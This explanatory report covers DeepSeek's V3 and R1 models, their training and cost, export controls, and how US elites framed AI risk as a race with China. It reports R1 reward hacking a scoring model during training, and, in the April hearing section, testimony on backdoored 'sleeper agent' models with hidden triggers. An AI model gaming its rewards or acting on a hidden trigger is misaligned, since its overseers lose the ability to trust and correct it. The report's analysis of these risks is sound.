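# DeepSeek's January 2025 Releases and How American and Chinese Elites Framed AI Risk

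## What DeepSeek released, and how both capitals saw AI risk beforehand

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, in eastern China, founded in 2023 and tied to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. It was little known for most of 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a language model that anyone could download for free and that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models on the market. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company had before. Beijing celebrated, while many in Washington spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into a national effort to catch up.

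Before DeepSeek's January 2025 releases, scientists and some officials in both countries were already worried about loss of control, the risk that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The releases could have weakened that worry, since a government that thinks it is in a race has a motive to set aside precautions that take time, or strengthened it by showing Chinese officials how capable their own country's systems were. Judging whether opinion changed requires knowing what DeepSeek built, what it cost, and how elites in each country already viewed AI risk.

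### The releases and the market fall

DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December 2024. V3 is a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and it uses 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the model performed about as well as the leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

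A chat app followed on January 10, and R1 on January 20, together with an experimental sibling called R1-Zero. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced this type of model with o1 the previous September. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) described R1's performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1" and put the model under the MIT License, which permits commercial use. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Once people had copies, DeepSeek could not have withdrawn the model, even on Beijing's orders.

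On Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's American store, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent the same day. The loss is usually put at $589 billion, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was $279 billion, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1 percent. Electricity companies' shares also fell. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported a drop of 20 percent at Constellation Energy and more than a quarter at Vistra, two firms whose shares had soared because investors expected data centers to need their power.

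Investors reasoned that chipmakers would sell fewer chips if a good model needed far fewer of them. Analysts at the brokerage Cantor told clients the opposite the same day, arguing that cheaper AI would raise demand for computing. The timing is a little odd, because V3 and its low training cost had been public for a month, and R1 for a week. The fall is good evidence of investors' surprise but not of how far Chinese AI had come.

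### How R1 learned to reason

DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in some detail.

For R1-Zero, each training step used 32 questions from fields such as mathematics and coding, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked the final result against the known solution, or ran the code against a set of tests. It also gave credit for putting the reasoning in a marked-off section. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

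advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and limits how far each update can move the model from its earlier version. The model learns nothing from a question if its answers are all right or all wrong, because they all get the same score.

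After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" appeared five to seven times as often as at the start. DeepSeek had supplied no worked examples of such self-checking at this stage. But the base model's training data included many web pages with worked solutions, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

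R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

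That last round of training produced a small example of the problem behind worries about loss of control. Helpfulness has no correct answer to check against, so DeepSeek used a second model to score it. When training against those scores went on too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The model was exploiting flaws in the scoring and drifting from what its makers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek dealt with this by using the second model only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues call the general problem open. This is far from a system that nobody can stop, but it involves the same gap between the goal people intend and the goal they manage to specify, and DeepSeek's engineers had seen it first-hand.

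The results against o1 were close.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems (%) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
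| SimpleQA | factual recall (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek compiled these numbers, taking o1's from OpenAI's reports because the model was hard to access from mainland China. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 11 benchmark results for both models and finds o1 ahead on 6. Two of the 11 are the same programming contests scored in two ways, so it is just as fair to call the result an even split. Epoch AI judged o1 slightly better overall because companies tend to publish tests on which their own models do well. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

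### What the $5.6 million bought

Much of the alarm in January 2025 came from DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost less than $6 million. Readers can reproduce the figure from the company's report. Training on each trillion tokens took DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours. Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

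| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

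Some American companies and officials doubted the figure. Epoch AI thought it plausible, and if anything a little high. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens of text takes roughly 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek's cluster could have done that in 55 days with its chips running at only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed.

So the sum is credible, but it covers very little. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and trial experiments. A rental price also leaves out salaries and what a company spends to buy and house its own chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimates in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's total spending on servers is about $1.6 billion. This outside estimate includes machines that High-Flyer also uses for trading, but it gives an idea of how much more a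 company must spend to be able to attempt a training run than the run itself costs.

DeepSeek did not disclose R1's own cost until September 2025, when the paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the $294,000 came on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. In January, with no figure for R1 available, many people used V3's. McKenna divided the "under $6 million" by the reported cost of developing o1 and got 3 to 5 percent. Using V3's figure for R1 makes little difference to the result, since the reasoning stage adds only about 5 percent. The serious mistake is to compare the rental value of one final run with a rival's full cost of developing a model. DeepSeek was more efficient than its American competitors by almost every account, but nobody could have worked out by how much from those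 two numbers.

### The H800 and American export controls

Washington had been trying to keep the best chips out of China through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. The October 2022 rule stopped Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The rule covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 to fall outside it. The H800 had slower connections than the H100 but, according to SemiAnalysis, the same computing power. Much of the engineering in V3 went into working around those slower connections.

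A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the rules, dropped the data-exchange test, according to its official summary. Officials said a new threshold would cover the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the change, according to *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank. By that account the company broke no rule, and R1 showed a gap in the first version of the controls. But American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the ban, which Nvidia denied, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The public evidence does not settle which account is correct.

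R1 did not show that chips had stopped mattering. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the release as contrary to what the export controls were supposed to achieve, which is fair if they were supposed to stop China from training any first-rate model. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, thought the controls could still serve a more modest aim, which was to slow the spread of powerful AI through China's economy and military. They pointed out that the controls had only begun to have a real effect in October 2023, and that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to computing power as his main obstacle.

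### Two gaps

The argument about chips concerns the capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, usually measured in months or test scores. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared V3 with American models and guessed that the gap was about six months. Later measurements vary considerably with the method. The concern gap is the difference between how seriously American and Chinese elites take loss of control. "Elites" here means senior officials, legislators and company leaders, along with the scientists and advisers who have access to them.

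A narrower gap in capability doesn't imply a narrower gap in concern. China may become more worried about AI as it catches up, and America may become less worried as its lead shrinks, but test scores can't establish that either will happen. If Americans start out more concerned, the concern gap closes whether Beijing becomes more worried or Washington becomes less so. Anyone who fears loss of control would welcome the first change and dread the second, so the level of concern on each side needs tracking as well as the gap.

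Public statements are usually evidence of risk framing, meaning which danger a speaker treats as the main one, such as misuse, data theft, loss of control or falling behind a rival. In race framing, AI is mainly a contest between countries, and the chief danger is that the other side wins. DeepSeek itself framed the risk as misuse. The ethics statement in the revised R1 paper covers users who trick the model into giving plans for explosives and people who retrain the public version to remove its safeguards. It does not cover loss of control.

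### Late 2024 in Washington and Beijing

American policy at the end of 2024 contained both framings. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and its list of dangerous capabilities included evading human control through deception. His administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department that had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. (The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.) In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, opened its recommendations with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. It used the term to mean AI at least as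 good as people at every kind of mental work.

Powerful people in Washington were already framing AI as a race before most of them had heard of DeepSeek, which matters for any claim about the company's influence. The Manhattan Project proposal came a month before V3. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets fell. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer.

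Beijing's view of AI risk was less clear. Until late 2022, "AI safety" in Chinese policy had mostly meant controlling what the public could read and see, according to a history of that policy from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. After ChatGPT, a growing number of senior academics with government connections began to talk about catastrophic risks, including loss of human control, and China sent representatives to the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Third Plenum of July 2024, a gathering of senior Communist Party officials that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for the country to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Some observers took this as a sign that the state would start work on the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. But the phrase is broad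 enough to cover censorship too, and months later China still had no government-backed institute like the American and British ones, though a group of Chinese companies signed safety commitments that December.

Judging by institutions, the American government had done more about loss of control by the end of 2024 than the Chinese government, and in China the concern was mostly among scientists. This is a rough measure, since leaders can worry in private and a country can have a safety institute without its president caring much about it. The only meeting between officials of the two governments specifically about AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, suggests the same difference. The United States sent some of its most technical people to talk about safety, while China sent a delegation made up largely of diplomats, who had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

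## How officials and legislators in Washington reacted

Leading politicians in Washington began to speak publicly about DeepSeek on Monday, January 27, 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and ally of President Trump, had already called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI 'Arms Race' With China*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase on the Senate floor that day. His short speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *Artificial Intelligence* (Schumer, 2025), also referred to "today's announcement from China", although R1 had been released a week earlier.

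### The first two days

That evening Trump told House Republicans at their retreat near Miami that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", The Hill reported. He said those industries had to concentrate on winning. He added that DeepSeek could be "very much a positive development", because companies might now get the same result for less money. Earlier in the speech he had boasted of starting "the largest deregulation campaign in history", according to the official transcript, *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida* (2025). He saw a danger that American companies would lose, and he wanted them to compete harder.

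Trump stuck to this view. When a reporter later asked him whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said "No" and called it "a very good development", according to the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, was a little more guarded. She told reporters on January 28 that the National Security Council was looking into possible security concerns, and blamed the Biden administration, which she said had "sat on their hands" while China developed the model.

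In a longer speech the same day, published by Senate Democrats as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind "everywhere", in its economy, its military and its science. He called DeepSeek "jarring" but said it was nothing compared with what would happen if China were first to artificial general intelligence. He wanted Congress to pass legislation and spend what it took to win. He did not mention loss of control, though artificial general intelligence is the technology that prompts that worry.

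### Sacks and the Biden order

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew the most specific policy lesson. In a January 27 post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO", which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added, "Obviously not". Biden's order had counted the ability to evade human control among the dangerous capabilities of AI, so this is the clearest early case of an official using DeepSeek to argue against a policy that dealt with loss of control.

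R1 is poor evidence for what Sacks claimed. He needed to show that the order had slowed American companies, but his post named no model it had delayed. OpenAI released o1 while the order was in force. The day after his post, Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

Sacks was also too quick to assume that Chinese companies faced no rules. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. Much of what Chinese policy called "AI safety" was about controlling content, so Sacks had a point if he meant rules requiring tests for dangerous capabilities. But DeepSeek did not catch up by working in an unregulated country. Leavitt's complaint is also in tension with his, since she faulted the same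 administration for doing too little.

R1 does support a weaker argument, that if the American lead is a few months rather than a few years, any delay uses up a larger share of it. That argument counts against every precaution that takes time, whether or not Biden's order did any harm.

DeepSeek gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. By January 23, four days before the market fall, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI and signed a new one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*.

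### The Sputnik comparison and its critics

People who compared DeepSeek's release to Sputnik pointed to how surprising it was. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* noted that many people had thought American companies were two or three years ahead. R1 then matched o1 at a small fraction of the price, using chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Those making the comparison reasoned that if clever engineering could make up for a shortage of chips, neither money nor export controls would protect the American lead.

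Several analysts thought the Sputnik comparison was misleading. Huw Roberts, writing for RUSI, defined a true Sputnik moment as one in which China surpasses American capabilities, and R1 had not done that. He could imagine it happening if China used AI across its economy so effectively that Americans slowly realized they had pursued the wrong goal, or if Chinese scientists made rapid progress with a different kind of AI, such as systems modeled on the brain. Yasir Atalan of CSIS stressed that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and research. He also thought a single launch was a bad model for a contest in which each side builds on what the other publishes.

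Atalan warned that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a real Sputnik moment unless the United States built more AI infrastructure, supported open-source development and reworked its export controls.

Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, was more ambivalent. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek's Sputnik Moment* (Goodrich 2025), he called the market panic "mostly a misunderstanding", because DeepSeek had far more computing power than the headlines suggested, including 10,000 A100 chips bought in 2021. But he also thought the American lead was more like three to six months than the two years Americans believed. When asked whether R1 was a Sputnik moment, he said it was too early to tell, and that it would be good if the scare led Washington to invest in science.

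The critics were right about the technology, but a rival that is still behind can shock a country into action. The better test of the Sputnik comparison is what the government did next. Washington founded NASA the year after Sputnik. By the end of April 2025, Congress had passed no law in response to DeepSeek, and the most important new measure was a license requirement for one type of chip.

Roberts, Atalan and Goodrich all asked how China's progress compared with America's, so they still framed AI as a race. The Diplomat's article on technology companies came closer to questioning that frame. It argued that treating Chinese AI only as a threat would draw attention away from misuse by rogue groups and from chances to work with China on governance. It also noted that the companies promoting the idea of an arms race stood to make a lot of money from it.

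### Two bills

On January 29, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to cut almost all ties between American and Chinese AI. In his announcement, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), he warned that Americans were strengthening an adversary and that all the money and data flowing into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States".

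The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) goes far beyond DeepSeek. Starting 180 days after enactment, the bill would ban the import of AI technology developed in China and the export of American AI technology to China. "Technology" covers anything that "could be used to contribute" to AI capabilities, so downloading R1 would probably count as an import. The bill would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. Fines would run up to $100 million for an organization and $1 million for an individual, and an offender would lose federal funding for five years. A year after enactment, the bill would also ban investment in Chinese AI companies that help the military, build surveillance tools or are involved in human rights abuses.

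Hawley's bill, which would require Americans to keep AI out of Chinese hands, includes in its definition of artificial intelligence systems that act "without significant human oversight". He did not treat this lack of oversight as a danger in the bill, though he later sponsored another on testing advanced AI. His critics also argued in terms of the race with China. In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) objected that the bill could damage America's technical dominance. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and Legilist lists no later action.

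A narrower proposal to ban DeepSeek from federal employees' government devices had wider support. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, announced the bill on February 6. The official record of the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists 17 cosponsors from both parties. Congress had already banned TikTok from government devices, and *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) described the new bill as a similar policy.

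The bill's two sponsors, Gottheimer and LaHood, were mainly worried about data. According to *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), Americans were sharing contracts and financial records with the chatbot, and its code could pass user data to China Mobile, a state-owned company. Gottheimer called this "a five alarm national security fire" and also mentioned disinformation, while LaHood spoke of a technology race that the United States must not lose. The concern about data was reasonable for DeepSeek's app and website, which send what users type to servers in China, but it does not apply to people who run the open weights on their own machines.

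### The April hearing

On April 8, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". The witnesses included Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank. In his written testimony, Fist (2025) called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He wrote that Sputnik was a leap in capability, whereas DeepSeek's best work matched American models from about eight months earlier.

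He also played down DeepSeek's efficiency. By his estimate V3 took about a tenth of the computing resources of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of similar ability that had reportedly finished training eight months before. He set this against an industry trend in which the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, and concluded that V3 was not far off the trend. But over eight months the trend predicts a much smaller saving:

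4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5

A tenfold saving is about four times better than that. The estimate for Claude is rough, but by Fist's own numbers DeepSeek had more than kept pace.

The part of Fist's testimony most relevant to loss of control was about models trained to act normally until they meet a trigger, such as a certain date or signs that they are running inside an American organization. Anthropic researchers had built such "sleeper agents" in experiments. He thought the risk was low while people used Chinese models only as chatbots, but would grow once companies used agents based on those models (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to do research or maintain software.

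This resembles loss of control in that a system acts against its users' wishes and they may not be able to detect it, but here somebody else intended the behavior. Fist is concerned about a foreign government planting a backdoor, so his argument would be much weaker if the model came from a trusted country. A system that developed unwanted goals during training would be just as dangerous if it came from California.

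Fist proposed much the same remedies that researchers worried about loss of control had been asking for, though the dangers he described overlapped less with theirs. He wanted an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer. He wrote that this would help find backdoors and give people "more precise control" over AI, and he suggested paying for it partly from the defense budget. He also proposed a government team, possibly inside the AI Safety Institute, to assess foreign models before they made headlines. He presented these measures to Congress as a way to make American AI more reliable and so more competitive.

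Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, warned in his testimony that the Chinese Communist Party was exporting "digital authoritarianism". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, criticized the Trump administration's cuts to federal agencies and feared further cuts at the bodies that fund research and set technical standards, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*.

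### The Select Committee's report and the H20 chip

The longest official response came on April 16 from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan panel set up to study competition with China. Its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), calls the company "a profound threat to our nation's security" and accuses it of sending Americans' data to China through its app, censoring its model's answers, copying American models, and using restricted chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman, called DeepSeek "a weapon in the Chinese Communist Party's arsenal" in the accompanying release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025).

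The evidence varies in quality. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that it stores user data in China, but the Select Committee concedes that the extent of any transfer through China Mobile is "unconfirmed". The committee also reports that the chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of its answers on topics the Party considers sensitive. The press release left out the limit to sensitive topics, so a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek manipulates 85 percent of everything it writes.

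The copying accusation concerns distillation, training one model on the output of another. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used OpenAI models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had broken American companies' terms of service. Its evidence came largely from DeepSeek's competitors, and it did not publish the underlying records. DeepSeek admits that its web data contained OpenAI text, but that does not establish a deliberate scheme.

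On chips, the report relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 from Nvidia:

- 10,000 A100s
- 10,000 H800s
- 10,000 H100s
- 30,000 H20s

The committee wrote that "tens of thousands" of these chips were "currently restricted", which was true when its report came out. But DeepSeek bought its A100s before the first controls and could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and Washington did not restrict the H20 until the month of the report. On these figures, only the H100s suggest a violation, and SemiAnalysis's number for them is an outside estimate.

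Liu and Widder (2026) argue in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that officials' reasoning about export controls was circular: the controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese company did well with it, and officials took that result as a reason for more controls. This fairly describes the argument about the H800, but it is less fair to the committee's worries about smuggling through Singapore, which would be a problem however good DeepSeek's models were.

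The committee recommended extending export controls to the H20, giving the agency that enforces them more money, and banning the federal government from buying Chinese AI models. Its second set of proposals dealt with "strategic surprise", by which it meant an adversary with a decisive weapon. It wanted security agencies to track China's progress toward artificial general intelligence and draw up contingency plans for competition over it. The instruction to "evaluate frontier AI models for safety and security" appears once, in a long list of tasks for federal agencies, with no mention of models that escape human control.

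In one passage, the committee's framing strongly shaped its reading of Chinese regulations. The regulations require companies to ensure the "controllability" of their algorithms, which the committee took as a way for the state to influence what AI systems do. That may well be right, but the committee did not consider that "controllability" can also mean keeping a system under human control, which is what Americans who fear loss of control want from their own companies.

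By then the administration had restricted the H20, which had been the most powerful AI chip Nvidia could sell to China without a license. Goodrich noted in February that members of both parties were calling for limits on the chip because it was well suited to running models for many users. Officials told Nvidia on April 9 that it would need a license, and on April 14 that the rule would last indefinitely. The government's stated reason, according to the company's filing (Nvidia, 2025), was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, and in May it reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025).

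It is hard to establish how much DeepSeek influenced the decision. The government's explanation, as Nvidia reported it, did not name DeepSeek. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quotes a think tank's view that the machine DeepSeek used to train V3 was "likely in breach" of existing rules on supercomputers. The Taipei Times (2025), citing The New York Times, reported that the administration was also considering penalties on DeepSeek and a ban on American use of its chatbot. The White House's concern about chips did not last. Trump later allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200, a move Schumer attacked in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*.

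### Which dangers they named

| Reaction (2025) | Danger named | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's speech, January 27 | American companies losing to China | compete harder |
| Sacks's post, January 27 | rules that slow American companies | revoking Biden's order |
| Schumer's speech, January 28 | China reaching general intelligence first | legislation and investment |
| Hawley's bill, January 29 | American money, data and research helping China | bans on trade, joint research and investment |
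| Government-devices bill, February 6 | data collection, disinformation | ban on federal devices |
| Fist's testimony, April 8 | hidden backdoors, being caught off guard | export controls, a team of experts, interpretability research |
| H20 license rule, April 9 | chips reaching a Chinese supercomputer | license for exports |
| Select Committee report, April 16 | data collection, censorship, copying, chip leakage, an AI weapon | wider export controls, procurement ban, monitoring of China |

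Mike Sexton of Third Way, a center-left think tank, predicted in *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release*, published on February 10, 2025, that accelerationism "may become Republican orthodoxy". He meant the belief that faster AI development is a moral duty, because AI will end scarcity, and that slowing it down for safety's sake is immoral. He thought the bipartisan agreement on guardrails could suffer, and that AI's risks "could mutate in obscurity" while Washington and Silicon Valley pushed ahead.

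This description was close to accurate for the White House in early 2025, but it fits Republicans in Congress less well. Hawley wanted to fine companies up to $100 million for working with Chinese researchers, and Moolenaar wanted much tighter rules for Nvidia. Even the administration was willing to cost Nvidia billions of dollars. These Republicans accepted heavy burdens on American technology companies to hold China back, which a consistent accelerationist would find hard to defend.

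Sexton's worry about neglected risks has more support, though silence on loss of control is stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Nobody would expect a bill about government phones or a license for chips to address it. Schumer and the Select Committee are better evidence, because both looked ahead to artificial general intelligence and described the danger as China having it first. Their statements still do not show that DeepSeek changed their minds, since the releases coincided with a new administration. But the Select Committee did hear testimony about loss of control that June.

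## What AI companies and safety researchers argued from DeepSeek

American AI companies had been warning Washington about China for years before R1, and within days of the market fall they were explaining what the model's release meant. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that R1 justified tighter limits on chips, while OpenAI and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz used it to argue for fewer rules in the United States. Several well-known AI scientists feared that a closer race would leave less time to make the technology safe.

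### Amodei and the cost curve

Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* at the end of January to rebut the idea that DeepSeek had made the chip controls pointless. He began by arguing that models improve fairly predictably as companies spend more on training. Better methods and hardware also lower the price of any given level of ability, by about fourfold a year on Amodei's guess. Companies use the savings to train better models, and spend as much as before or more, because extra ability is worth so much to them.

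He then placed V3 on this curve. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", and on the trend an equally good model should since have become three or four times cheaper. Amodei also judged V3 to be weaker than the best American models, by about a factor of two in training cost, which doubles the expected saving:

4 × 2 = 8

V3 could therefore cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. Eight times DeepSeek's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few" tens of millions. Amodei thought the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach the lower cost.

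R1 impressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, less than V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, which for a short time let any company with a strong base model catch up with o1. He expected this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

The calculation is consistent, but two of its numbers are Amodei's own guesses. His team estimated in a 2020 publication that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year, and he raised this to four to allow for faster progress and better hardware. Without his other guess, the discount for V3's quality, the trend predicts only a three- or fourfold saving, and DeepSeek probably did better than that. Tim Fist's testimony to Congress in April had this problem because he treated the two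 models as similar in ability. Still, a factor of two is only six months of progress at fourfold a year, so Amodei could be wrong about the discount and still be right that V3 had not changed the economics of AI.

Amodei's argument about chips follows from the curve. He expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips, and if China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. If China did get them, it could put more of its talent and industry into military uses and perhaps take the lead in everything. He thought smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, roughly the value of the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly had, but not $100 billion worth. He also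 wanted to ban the H20, which the administration restricted in April.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposite view the same week, arguing that the controls might be speeding China up because its engineers were learning to do more with less. Amodei denied that scarcity was the main cause of DeepSeek's success, since the company had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as a major American lab. That is a reasonable answer, but if DeepSeek was not short of chips, its success is weak evidence about whether a shortage would speed China up or slow it down.

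A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum discussion, raised a different problem, that China could steal the first such models almost at once and so would "have" them regardless of the chip controls. The commenter conceded that China might still lack the computing power to run enough copies to compete. Limiting how many copies China can run is a narrower but more plausible purpose for the controls than the one Amodei gave.

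### What a lead is for

Amodei did not mention safety, loss of control or alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The omission is striking because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI in alarm at its pace of progress, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He framed AI as a race, naming Chinese military dominance as the danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites his essay as an example of the "dominance doctrine", the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. It notes that people who hold this view assume the builders can keep the system under control.

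A lead can also serve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to pause and do extra alignment work at the critical moment. On this reasoning, chip controls provide time for that work, and fear of losing control of AI is one reason to want them.

In his essay, Amodei proposed a different use for the lead. He hoped that AI systems would help build smarter ones, so that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A country doing that has to keep going at full speed through the period in which Aschenbrenner wanted it to slow down. It can divide its lead between the two aims, but any months used for one are unavailable for the other.

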